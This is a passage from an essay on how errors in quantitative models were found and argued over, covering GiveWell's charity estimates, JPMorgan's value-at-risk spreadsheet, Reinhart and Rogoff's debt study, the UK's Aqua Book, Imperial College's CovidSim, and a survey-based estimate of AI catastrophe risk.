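GiveWell concluded that a worm specialist checking the estimate independently would have caught the errors, so probably none had checked it. From then on, GiveWell was reluctant to give any weight to DCP2 figures that it could not fully understand and check. Nick Beckstead, commenting on the post, thought this went too far. He still saw a 90% chance that simple mistakes had not put another highly rated DCP2 estimate off by a factor of 100, and a 70% chance that they had not put it off by a factor of 10.

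Beckstead was right that one chapter is a small sample, and GiveWell had chosen this estimate partly because it looked odd. But the top-ranked estimates are the most likely to contain errors in their favour, because such errors raise their rank. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the average figure in DCP2 but much stronger evidence about the best buys, which donors act on.

### Readers check GiveWell

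GiveWell published its spreadsheets and asked readers to look for mistakes. At the end of 2012, David Barry, a supporter, worked through the deworming calculations. By then GiveWell was relying mostly on the Kenyan trial, which had followed dewormed children into adulthood and found that those in paid jobs earned about 29% more than a comparison group. In *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness*, Barry reported that a faulty Excel formula had wrongly divided the harm from schistosomiasis among three kinds of symptom. Fixing it changed some intermediate figures a lot but the final estimates by only about 10%.

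Barry's disagreements with GiveWell's assumptions mattered more. GiveWell's staff discounted future income at 5% a year, and Barry thought 1.5% to 2% was more accurate. He also doubted that a Kenyan district with unusually heavy infections was representative of the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. With his preferred inputs, a dollar spent on deworming did 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to a poor household in cash. The staff's estimates ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 times. Barry noted that several of his changes had cancelled each other out and that someone could still persuade him that he was wrong by a factor of five. GiveWell kept the 5% rate and discussed paying him to do more checking.

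The largest challenge came in 2022 from McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness. GiveWell's model assumed that the income gain from deworming lasted 40 years without declining. But the Kenyan researchers had surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and the measured gain shrank each time. The Happier Lives Institute calculated a decline of 12% a year, which cut the total benefit by 60% and would have put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its funding threshold. GiveWell already knew about this pattern but had never publicly explained why it assumed a constant gain.

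Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that the organisation had given the decline too little weight, but thought that the critics had overstated its effect. They had started the decline from the average of the three surveys. If the gain really falls over time, it must start above the average. The first survey implied a starting value of 0.012 in the model's units, not 0.006. Cohen also thought that the three results might be noisy measurements of a constant gain. A simplified calculation, with later income discounted at GiveWell's usual 4% a year, shows how much these two points matter:

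| Assumption about the income gain | Total over 40 years, compared with GiveWell's model |
|---|---|
| Constant at 0.006 | 100% |
| Starts at 0.006 and falls 12% a year | 32% |
| Starts at 0.012 and falls 12% a year | 63% |
| Half weight on the first row, half on the third | 82% |

The third dispute was about GiveWell's earlier decision to cut the Kenyan result by 87% because its staff found it implausibly large. Cohen said they would make a smaller cut if the measured gain turned out to be smaller. The Happier Lives Institute thought this looked like changing one part of a model to preserve the answer after finding a fault in another.

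Cohen's defence used Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose that the prior belief is an effect of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a study finds 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its squared standard deviation, which gives the prior belief 16 times the weight of the study:

(16 × 0.5 + 1 × 10) / 17 ≈ 1.06

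If the study had found 5 instead of 10, the answer would be 0.76. Halving the study's result lowers the answer by only 28%, because the prior belief contributes the same 0.47 (8/17) in both cases. So Cohen was right that the discount should shrink when the result does, but the critics could hardly have known this, since the reasoning was not on GiveWell's website. The example also shows how sharply a sceptical prior belief can reduce a result, here from 10 to about 1.

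In February 2023 McGuire and colleagues added a note to their post accepting that a higher starting value was reasonable and the reduction was closer to 10% to 30%. GiveWell settled on 10% that April. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, gave equal weight to a real decline and to noise. According to Kaplan, who worked on GiveWell's communications, its overall view of deworming hardly changed. Cohen had earlier estimated that a reduction of 10% to 30% would have lowered deworming funding since late 2019 by $2 million to $8 million, out of $55 million.

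Other doubts about deworming are harder to settle by recalculation. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that a 2015 reanalysis of the Kenyan study found errors and missing data, and that supporters of deworming then criticised the reanalysis. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues' *Economic losers* presents a separate model by the charity analysts SoGive, which rated deworming at 6 to 10 times the value of cash, when GiveWell's estimate was 12 to 19 times. Both teams relied on much the same evidence, so the twofold difference between their estimates is a fair indication of how much depends on judgement.

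### Errors too small to matter

Also in 2022, a health economist who posts under the name Froolow rebuilt most of GiveWell's main model from scratch. The results were within 35% of GiveWell's for every charity except the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Froolow thought GiveWell had made a serious mistake there. In its model for a different charity, which gives children malaria drugs, GiveWell assumed that preventing one malaria death also prevents half a death from other causes, but it left this out of the bed net model.

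GiveWell answered the review item by item. Its estimate for bed nets started from trials that counted deaths from all causes, so it already included indirect deaths, while its estimate for drugs started from malaria cases. Froolow accepted this explanation. The biggest discrepancy between the two versions therefore came largely from the reviewer's misunderstanding. This is a common risk when re-implementing a model if its original authors have not explained why two similar calculations differ.

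GiveWell replied that each listed item was either not an error or too small to change a grant. In one of the small items, GiveWell added risks of loss together, so a 10% risk that someone misappropriates a donation and a 5% risk that the monitoring is false would total 15%. But money that has already gone missing can't be wasted again, so the combined loss is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. GiveWell acknowledged the reasoning and expected that fixing such cases could change its estimates by around 5%, which would rarely affect a decision.

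That is a sensible standard for an organisation choosing between grants, because a charity rated at 15 times the value of cash is a better choice than one rated at 8 even if both figures are 5% too high. It suits readers less well if they use the published figures for something else, such as a comparison with a charity that GiveWell hasn't assessed. The errors can also add up if they are mostly in the same direction. Froolow still thought GiveWell was inconsistent about how households share income, since it divided cash among 4.7 people but used a different method for deworming. GiveWell had done this on purpose, because a household may have several earners.

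Froolow's main complaint was that the model had no uncertainty analysis. Several entrants in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work agreed. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, promised low and high values for the main inputs and simple Monte Carlo simulations for some programmes. In its example, the best estimate for bed nets in Uganda was 18 times the value of cash, with a 50% chance that the true value was between 7 and 27 times.

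GiveWell rejected Noah Haber's proposal to rank charities by the 20th percentile of the simulated results. Haber was worried about the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the options with the highest estimates to be overestimated. GiveWell argued that it already guards against this by marking down doubtful inputs, as it does with deworming, and that a second penalty would correct for the same problem twice. It also conceded that it cannot tell whether its markdowns are the right size, because nobody observes the true effects.

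In 2023 GiveWell's staff looked for flaws in their own research, an exercise known as red teaming, and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work in their analysis of their four top charities. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that acting on these led to about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million that it would have made, out of roughly $340 million. Most of these changes came from comparing several sources for how many people a disease kills, instead of relying on one. In Chad, for example, GiveWell had been using a source that greatly underestimated malaria deaths.

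None of those were formula errors. Barry's formula error changed GiveWell's estimates by about 10%, and Froolow's accepted point changed them by about 5%, while checks of where the numbers came from redirected tens of millions of dollars. Even in DCP2, where the errors were huge, the arithmetic was mostly correct, but people misunderstood what the numbers meant.

In 2025, GiveWell also tested language models as reviewers of its research in six areas. Staff found that about 85% of the criticisms were irrelevant, mistaken or unlikely to matter, according to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). By December the useful share had risen from about 15% to around 30%, though the models still struggled with the large spreadsheets behind the estimates. But in August 2026, GiveWell reported that it had trained an AI model to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness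 models under human supervision. The AI took over checks that staff had found tedious. GiveWell had less success using AI to criticise the research itself.

### JPMorgan's value at risk

A charity evaluator can publish its spreadsheets because it benefits from corrections. Banks treat theirs as trade secrets, and regulators have also kept parts of their bank stress test models secret. The best-documented spreadsheet error in banking became public only because the bank lost about $6 billion.

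By early 2012, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. The bank limited such positions using a measure called *value at risk*, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be.

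The simplest way to calculate VaR is to assume that daily changes in value follow a bell curve. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so:

VaR = 1.645 × daily volatility × value of the position

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the daily percentage changes. A $1 billion position with a volatility of 2% has a VaR of about $33 million. Real models are more complicated, particularly for derivatives, but their results also depend heavily on volatility.

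The investment office was exceeding its VaR limit in January 2012 when the bank approved a new model for it. The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, into which someone had to copy data by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, its developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The formula divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the two versions give:

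(110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

(110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that this probably had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two" and lowering the VaR.

An error like this changes the number of days when losses exceed the VaR by a larger proportion than it changes the VaR itself. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed half the true 95% VaR on about 20% of days. If the error had halved the whole figure, a bank expecting losses to exceed its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year would have had about 50 such days. Comparing the model's figures with a few months of actual profits and losses would have exposed this, but according to the task force, the bank's reviewers did only limited testing of this kind before approving the model.

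In April 2012 the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the investment office in the first quarter. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that the bank went back to the old model in May and restated the figure as $129 million. The new model's figure was 52% of the old model's. The formula error may not explain the entire difference, because the two models differed in other ways and the task force did not say how much of the reduction came from the error. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* noted concerns that the bank had not adequately disclosed the change of model to investors.

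The faulty formula made the traders' positions look safer when a correct figure might have forced the traders to reduce them, but it did not make them take those positions. Even a VaR of $129 million would not have prepared anyone for a loss of $6 billion, because VaR estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, and this loss built up over months in a market where the bank's positions were too large to sell.

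How the model got through review is more worrying than the slip. A Senate subcommittee, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, called it an "untested, unautomated, error prone VaR model". The man who developed and operated it worked for the traders, not the risk managers, and had never built a VaR model before. Yet the bank had a review process, and a risk committee had approved the model, as CFO reported. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, criticised the task force for lacking independence as well. Its report was consistent with the view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who had already concluded that he was not very culpable.

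### Growth in a time of debt

Three months after JPMorgan's report, a spreadsheet error in an economics paper attracted far more attention. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported average growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. It was about 3% to 4% a year when public debt was below 90% of national income, and −0.1% when debt was above that level. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the 90% threshold as a reason to cut public spending after the financial crisis.

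Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result for a class and couldn't. They sent him their spreadsheet when he asked. In April 2013, he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a critique in which they calculated average growth at debt levels above 90% of GDP as 2.2%, not −0.1%. They found three main causes of the difference.

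The first and most famous error was a formula that averaged only 15 of the 20 rows it should have, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Three of these countries had spent time above the threshold, and each grew by at least 2.6% a year on average while there.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by an average of 2.6% over its five years of high debt, but the exclusion left only 1951, when it shrank by 7.6%.

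The third cause was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years and then averaged the countries, so New Zealand's single year counted as much as Britain's 19. Herndon and colleagues gave every year the same weight.

The effect of each choice, alone and in combination, follows from the country averages that Herndon and colleagues published:

| Choices applied | Average growth above 90% |
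|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Omitted rows | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Omitted rows and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Omitted rows and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A small copying error, −7.9% for New Zealand instead of −7.6%, accounts for the remaining 0.1 points.

Omitting the rows lowers the average by 0.3 points whether this error is applied first, taking the average from 2.2% to 1.9%, or last, taking it from 0.3% to 0.0%. Most of the total difference of 2.3 points comes from the interaction between the excluded years and the weighting. The exclusions left New Zealand with a single, terrible year, and the weighting made that year a seventh of the result. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline of 2.2% would have shown three equally small effects, much as the one-at-a-time table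 for the DICE climate model hid the importance of the backstop technology.

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error at once. They denied choosing which years to leave out and said the early data for those countries had not been ready when they wrote the paper. They defended equal weights as a way to stop a few countries with long periods of high debt from dominating the average. They also pointed out that their original paper had given a median growth rate of 1.6% above the threshold, and that in a 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart they had found 2.3% growth in long periods of high debt and 3.5% otherwise.

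Reinhart and Rogoff's defence of weighting countries equally is better than its reputation. Nineteen consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, since one long slump or boom affects many of them. But they are surely worth more than one year, and a method that counts them the same is fragile when some countries contribute so few years. Anyone who had looked at the seven country averages behind the −0.1% would have seen that one was −7.9% and none of the others was below −2%.

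The corrected figures still show slower growth when debt was above 90% of national income, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90%, but they no longer show a collapse at 90%. Neither version shows that debt causes slow growth, because a recession also raises the ratio of debt to income. Sometimes another event caused both, as in the late 1940s, when the United States had high debt and shrinking output because it had just fought a war and was demobilising.

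### The Aqua Book

In 2012, the UK Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin Trains to run the west coast railway between London and Scotland, and Virgin challenged the decision in court. While preparing their defence, officials found serious mistakes in the department's calculations, and the government cancelled the competition that October. The cancellation cost taxpayers about £50 million, mostly in refunds to the bidders.

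The mistakes were in a risk estimate. Each bidder had to guarantee a sum in case passenger revenue fell short, and officials set the amount using a model built for another purpose. An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's board, found that they had treated amounts in constant prices as if these already included inflation, which made the guarantees too small. At 2.5% inflation, a shortfall of £100 million in today's prices becomes £145 million after 15 years. The department had not given bidders the model, so they could not check how officials had calculated their figures.

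The Treasury's most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, then reviewed how the whole government checked its models. In his report, published in March 2013, he counted more than 500 models that were critical to the government's business. He recommended that a named senior official be responsible for each one, and that departments publish lists of these models. A working group set up after the review wrote a guide to checking analysis, the *Aqua Book* (short for "analytical quality assurance"), published in 2015.

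The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Officials must follow the recommendations or explain why they have not. One requirement is that somebody independent of the analyst check every piece of analysis. The checker can be anyone from a colleague to an external auditor, depending on the stakes and the complexity. The book separates *verification*, which tests whether a model does what its designers specified, from *validation*, which tests whether it suits the purpose, and the rail model failed both.

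Officials should also keep a log that records each assumption, its effect on the result, how reliable it is, who made it and who approved it. Such a log would have helped the Happier Lives Institute, which had to ask GiveWell why the benefits of deworming stayed constant for 40 years. Another suggested check is to compare results with independent sources, as GiveWell did when it compared the DCP2 spreadsheet's 11.2 million DALYs with the official figure of 31,000.

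A rule requiring an independent check works only if the checker does the job well. JPMorgan had such a rule and still approved its model. The book recommends checking in proportion to the risk, but officials have to judge the risk before they know what the checks will find. The people who ran the rail competition presumably did not expect errors in their spreadsheet to cost £50 million. The independent checker can also be a fellow official. That may well be enough to catch a wrong formula, but outsiders such as bidders and taxpayers can repeat the calculation only if the department publishes the model.

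The new edition adds guidance on publishing models. An actuary who helped to write it explained in the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) that much needed updating after ten years. In 2015 most government analysts used spreadsheets and commercial software. They now also use machine learning and other AI, and the book has added advice on assuring "black box" models, whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to explain. Officials can test the inputs and outputs of these models, but can't check their formulas cell by cell as they could in a spreadsheet.

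## 2020 to 2021: The release and testing of a Covid model

Five years after the first *Aqua Book*, the British government relied on a model whose code the public could not inspect. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London had written the program, now called CovidSim, to plan for influenza pandemics and adapted it for Covid in early 2020. Its results helped persuade ministers to order a national lockdown that March. The program was much harder to check than a spreadsheet because it had about 15,000 lines of code and used random numbers throughout.

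### Seventy million simulated people

CovidSim simulates an epidemic one person at a time. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program creates about 70 million simulated people, matches them to census figures for age and household size, and assigns them to homes, schools, universities and workplaces. When an infected person meets someone who isn't infected, the program draws a random number to determine whether the virus spreads. The probability depends on how long and how close the contact is and on the stage of the illness. More random draws determine who goes to hospital and who dies. To test a policy, the modellers reduce certain contacts once demand for intensive care reaches a chosen level.

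Ferguson's team published their projections on 16 March 2020 in a paper known as Report 9. They expected about half a million deaths in the UK if nobody acted to slow the virus. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge pointed out in Communications of the ACM that this was more than the country lost in the Second World War.

A few lines of arithmetic come close to that figure, much as Keepin's miniature scenarios did for the IIASA energy model. Report 9 used values of around 2.4 for R0, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. In a textbook model where everyone mixes at random, an R0 of 2.4 means that 88% of the population eventually catches the virus. With a death rate of about 1%, the total is:

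70 million × 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 620,000 deaths

So only a very large fault in the code could have made the headline figure badly wrong. Ferguson's team needed the detailed model to estimate how many deaths each combination of measures would prevent, which was a harder question.

Ferguson's team did not publish the code with the report. According to Wooldridge's summary, Ferguson said there had been no time for careful software engineering. He later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives, so tidying the program first could have led to many more deaths. The time pressure better explains why the code was untidy than why it was secret, since posting an untidy file takes minutes. The population data came from a closed source, so outsiders could not have run everything even with the code. The secrecy fed conspiracy theories, and the MP David Davis complained of "secret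 and potentially flawed calculations".

In April the team released a reworked version, after programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere had spent more than a month splitting the single huge file into parts and cleaning it up. John Carmack, a well-known video game developer who helped, says in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* that the code did better under error-finding tools than "a lot of more modern code", and that most of the bugs were in unused parts. The team had still not released the original program when Rice and colleagues published their paper in October.

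### Identical inputs, different outputs

On 6 May a former Google engineer, using the pseudonym Sue Denim, attacked the released code on a website that opposed the lockdown. Denim complained in *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (2020) that the program gave "critically different results" from identical inputs. In the main example, researchers at Edinburgh University who were testing the code ran it twice with the same settings, except that the second run loaded a saved copy of the network linking people to schools and workplaces. The two runs differed by about 80,000 deaths after 80 days.

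Some variation between runs is intentional. A real epidemic depends partly on chance, so modellers run the simulation with several seeds for the random draws and look at the spread of results. But the same seed should always give the same result. CovidSim takes four seeds. According to instructions from mrc-ide, the account under which Ferguson's centre publishes its code, two control how the population and its network are built, and the other two control the epidemic.

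The Edinburgh researchers had found a fault in the handling of these seeds. At one time the program had reset the sequence after preparing the network, so that it made no difference whether the network was new or saved. A later change to the code undid this. A tiny invented example shows the effect. Suppose a seed produces the draws 0.62, 0.08, 0.91, 0.27, 0.44 and 0.15, and that a person catches the virus if their draw is below 0.2. Building a new network uses up the first draw, but loading a saved one does not:

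| Person | Draw with a new network | Draw with a saved network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 (infected) | 0.62 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.08 (infected) |
| C | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.15 (infected) | 0.44 |

From then on, the two simulated epidemics share only their statistics. The programmer Niklas Holsti called this an error in the program but "not non-determinism", because each option on its own still gave a repeatable answer.

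The code also had a fault that did make its results unpredictable. To save time, several processor threads built the network at once, and where a person worked could depend on the order in which the threads ran. A programmer, tomgreen66 (2020), raised this on the project's website in *The codebase is deterministic* and was told that the resulting networks were all equally valid. He doubted it, because one thread could read a count that another had just changed, which might bias the assignments slightly. He also asked how anyone could tell whether a later edit had altered the results if they varied anyway. That seems to me the better objection, and it applies even if the networks were unbiased. Later in May the developers switched that part of the program to a single thread and reported no significant change apart from a new random network.

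Rice and colleagues found that changing the seeds moved total deaths by around 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. A five-day shift can make a large difference to the death toll on a particular date. Suppose, as a simplification, that an epidemic kills 500,000 people, that deaths at first double every five days, and that the running total follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Moving the curve by five days changes the running total near the middle of the epidemic by about 86,000 but leaves the final total the same. The gap of 80,000 deaths could therefore be mostly due to timing.

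Denim was right that the fault was real and that the developers had been too relaxed about it. They had advised users to average many runs, but the figures published in Report 9 came from one simulation per scenario. Denim also wanted every paper based on the code retracted and all academic epidemiology "defunded", but an effect of about 5% is weak support for those demands.

### What the certificate covers

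Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded the CODECHECK project in 2019 to rerun the programs behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Eglen's department, DAMTP, reported that he ran the released version of CovidSim on its computing cluster with help from Kacper Kornet. He used the team's own scripts to condense the output into two summary files, which were identical to the ones Ferguson had produced.

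The results did not match Report 9 exactly, but most of the differences were under 5%. The certificate gives three reasons for them: the team had removed the unpredictable step, replaced the closed population data with an open dataset, and averaged ten runs instead of using one.

This was a reproduction in the strict sense because it used the authors' code, scripts, seeds and number of threads. The University of Cambridge made clear that Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and Chawla (2020) reported in the *Nature* article *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* that the test did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy.

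The certificate also could not show whether the original, unreleased program had produced the numbers in Report 9. Denim had suggested that it might not produce them again. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues later got access to the program. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), they reported reproducing the results exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and not on a Linux machine.

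### A higher R0

Rice and colleagues, a group of Edinburgh physicists who had helped to test the code before its release, went further than rerunning it. They reproduced Report 9's main results and then changed the inputs to see what would have matched the real epidemic. CovidSim would have given a good forecast, they concluded, with an R0 of about 3.5. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the best fit between 3.0 and 3.5.)

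The same textbook model shows why R0 matters much more for some projections than for others:

| R0 | Share eventually infected with no measures | New cases in the fifth round of infection, from one case | Cut in transmission needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 88% | 80 | 58% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 243 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 525 | 71% |

If nobody does anything, raising R0 from 2.4 to 3.5 increases expected deaths by only about a tenth. But after five rounds of infection, roughly a month, the higher value produces more than six times as many new cases. Measures that cut transmission by 60% would end the epidemic if R0 were 2.4, but not if it were 3.5.

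The phrase "would have forecast" needs some care, because Rice and colleagues had hindsight. They also set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, while Ferguson's team had only the deaths reported up to 14 March. They acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have fitted the data. They argue that the lack of better input values in early March was not a failure of the model. That is fair to the programmers, but it would not have helped a minister much, who had to act on the model and its inputs together.

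Their most surprising result, already in Report 9's tables, was that closing schools and universities would increase total deaths if the government was also isolating cases, quarantining households and keeping people over 70 apart. The closures held back infection among the young, but when the measures ended, a later wave reached older people, who were much more likely to die. Rice and colleagues tested whether the extra deaths could instead come from children infecting relatives at home, and found that raising the household infection rate to an extreme level made little difference.

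However, the result depends on the assumptions that the main measures end after about three months and that no vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so deaths postponed beyond that point were often prevented altogether. Varying the model's other inputs could not have shown this.

### Nineteen inputs out of 940

Edeling and colleagues tested CovidSim's robustness by varying many of its inputs together. The model has 940 inputs by their count, and trying every combination of three values for just 19 of them would take more than a billion runs. They therefore used an adaptive method, which starts with every input at one setting and adds runs mainly for the inputs found to affect the result. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, both of which combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities.

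They varied 60 of the model's 940 inputs and found that 19 mattered. They did not test the other 880, which they set aside with advice from Ferguson's team, in many cases because the Covid simulations did not use them, as with the settings for vaccination.

The three most influential inputs were how far social distancing reduced contacts, how soon people with symptoms isolated, and the latent period between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Their first-order indices, which measure the effect of each input alone, added up to about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. Interactions between inputs accounted for roughly 10% to 20%, far less than in the DICE climate model.

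Edeling and colleagues also reported that CovidSim magnified uncertainty "by up to 300%". They divided the standard deviation of each input by its mean, which gave an average of 0.195, and did the same for the projected deaths. The answer for deaths was 0.61 in the stricter scenario, about three times as high, and 0.39 in the looser one, about twice as high. This sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model did nothing but multiply eight independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195. The relative spread of the result would be:

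√((1 + 0.195²)⁸ − 1) ≈ 0.59

That is also about three times the average input. A factor of three is to be expected when a result depends on several uncertain things at once, and it isn't a sign of bad code, but it is a strong reason not to publish just one number.

### How the projections compared with reality

For the stricter scenario, with an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The reworked code gave 9,500, which is 9% higher and so apparently an exception to "mostly under 5%". When Edeling and colleagues varied the 19 inputs, the average was almost double that, and a few combinations gave five or six times Report 9's figure. Part of the increase probably comes from the ranges they chose. For example, Report 9 assumed that people with symptoms would isolate after one day, but Edeling and colleagues used a range from half a day to three and a half days, with an average of two.

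The effects on projected deaths differed greatly in size:

| What changed | Effect on projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Random seeds alone | About 5% |
| Reworked code, new population data, ten runs instead of one | Mostly under 5% |
| 19 inputs, within plausible ranges | Average almost doubled, with a few results five or six times higher |
| R0 of 2.6 instead of 2.4, and a higher trigger for starting measures | From 9,500 to at least 50,000 |

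The public argument had been about the first two rows of the table. The Report 9 scenario had projected 8,700 deaths over more than two years, but on the figures that Rice and colleagues used, the real epidemic passed that number within four weeks of the report's publication. Eglen could reproduce Report 9's projections closely, but this one was still far too low.

Edeling and colleagues stress that Ferguson's team had not claimed to predict the coming months. The scenario assumed that distancing and closures would begin once 60 new patients a week needed intensive care. Edeling and colleagues estimated that the actual number was about 238 by the time all the measures were in place. Using that trigger did not make the simulated deaths match the observed ones, and neither did the looser scenario. In both of the main scenarios, the simulated epidemic started too slowly, and the observed deaths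 were mostly outside the range of results. CovidSim also did not explicitly model infection in hospitals and care homes, where a large share of the spread in Britain took place.

Nobody can check the projection of half a million deaths against what happened, because it assumed the government would do nothing, and the government acted. The textbook calculation shows that the projection still holds under large changes in R0, and the case for acting rested on it. Wooldridge judged the program "not pretty" but wrote that "this does not mean it was wrong". I think the choice between particular measures had much weaker support, because it depended on the inputs that affected the results most.

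The same thing happened with another Imperial paper, which estimated how well lockdowns had worked across Europe. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, reproduced its main findings and described the process as straightforward. Researchers in Sweden then argued in *Nature* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*.

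### How often research code runs

Most published code would do worse than CovidSim did. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 code files, written in the statistical language R, that researchers had deposited in a public archive. On the first attempt, 74% stopped with an error. After the team automatically repaired common problems, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still failed.

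Code can also run without an error and still not give the published answer. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected 27,271 notebooks, files that store code together with its results. They could install the required software for 10,388 of them. Of these, 1,203 ran to the end and 879 (about 8%) gave the same results as before. Fully automatic tests like these count a missing file as a failure, though a person would often fix it in a few minutes. Miske and colleagues, who checked social science papers by hand, had far more success when they had both the data and the code.

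Covid models have a poor record of reproducibility. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) could fully reproduce 4 of 100 randomly chosen papers and partly reproduce another 8. They fully reproduced 11 of the 100 most cited papers. Few of those teams probably had a month of help from Microsoft or faced public requests to see their code.

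## 2022 to 2025: Readers check the arithmetic of AI forecasts

Within four weeks of Report 9's publication, the actual death toll had passed one of its projections. Events may not test forecasts of advanced AI's arrival or dangers for years. Until then, outsiders can only check how the forecasters got from their inputs to their answer. In 2022 and 2025, readers on internet forums did this for two forecasts, because the forecasters had released a spreadsheet for one and the code for the other.

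### Six steps to catastrophe

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He split the risk into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised this estimate to about 10%.

Froolow, the health economist who rebuilt GiveWell's model, used the same chain in 2022 for an entry in an essay contest. The sponsor, a charity called the Future Fund, wanted arguments that would change its own estimates. It put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do everything people can. It counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change. Froolow surveyed 42 people from forums where AI risk is a regular topic. The contest version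 of the essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, lists their average answers:

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Average probability |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
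| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

The product is correct, but Froolow thought that multiplying averages hid the disagreement among the respondents. The essay used a method from a 2018 paper on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A program picked one person's answer to the first question, another person's answer to the second and so on, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and a high one can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

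Froolow's headline figure for the risk was 1.6%, about a tenth of the Future Fund's. One reader checked it with a single multiplication. By the essay's own results, there was a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least this much:

0.076 × 0.35 = 2.66%

So the overall risk could not be 1.6%. About 5% of the essay's results also showed a risk of 50% or more, which raises the minimum overall risk to about 3.4%.

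The 1.6% was a *geometric mean of odds*. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all n odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.7%.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether your chance of winning a game is 1% or 49%. Over many games you will win 25% of the time, which is the ordinary mean of the two chances. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. The reader who proposed this example gave 9.85% because they forgot to convert the odds back into a probability. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 a game on average, but someone who believed the 9% would expect to lose $11 a game and refuse to play.

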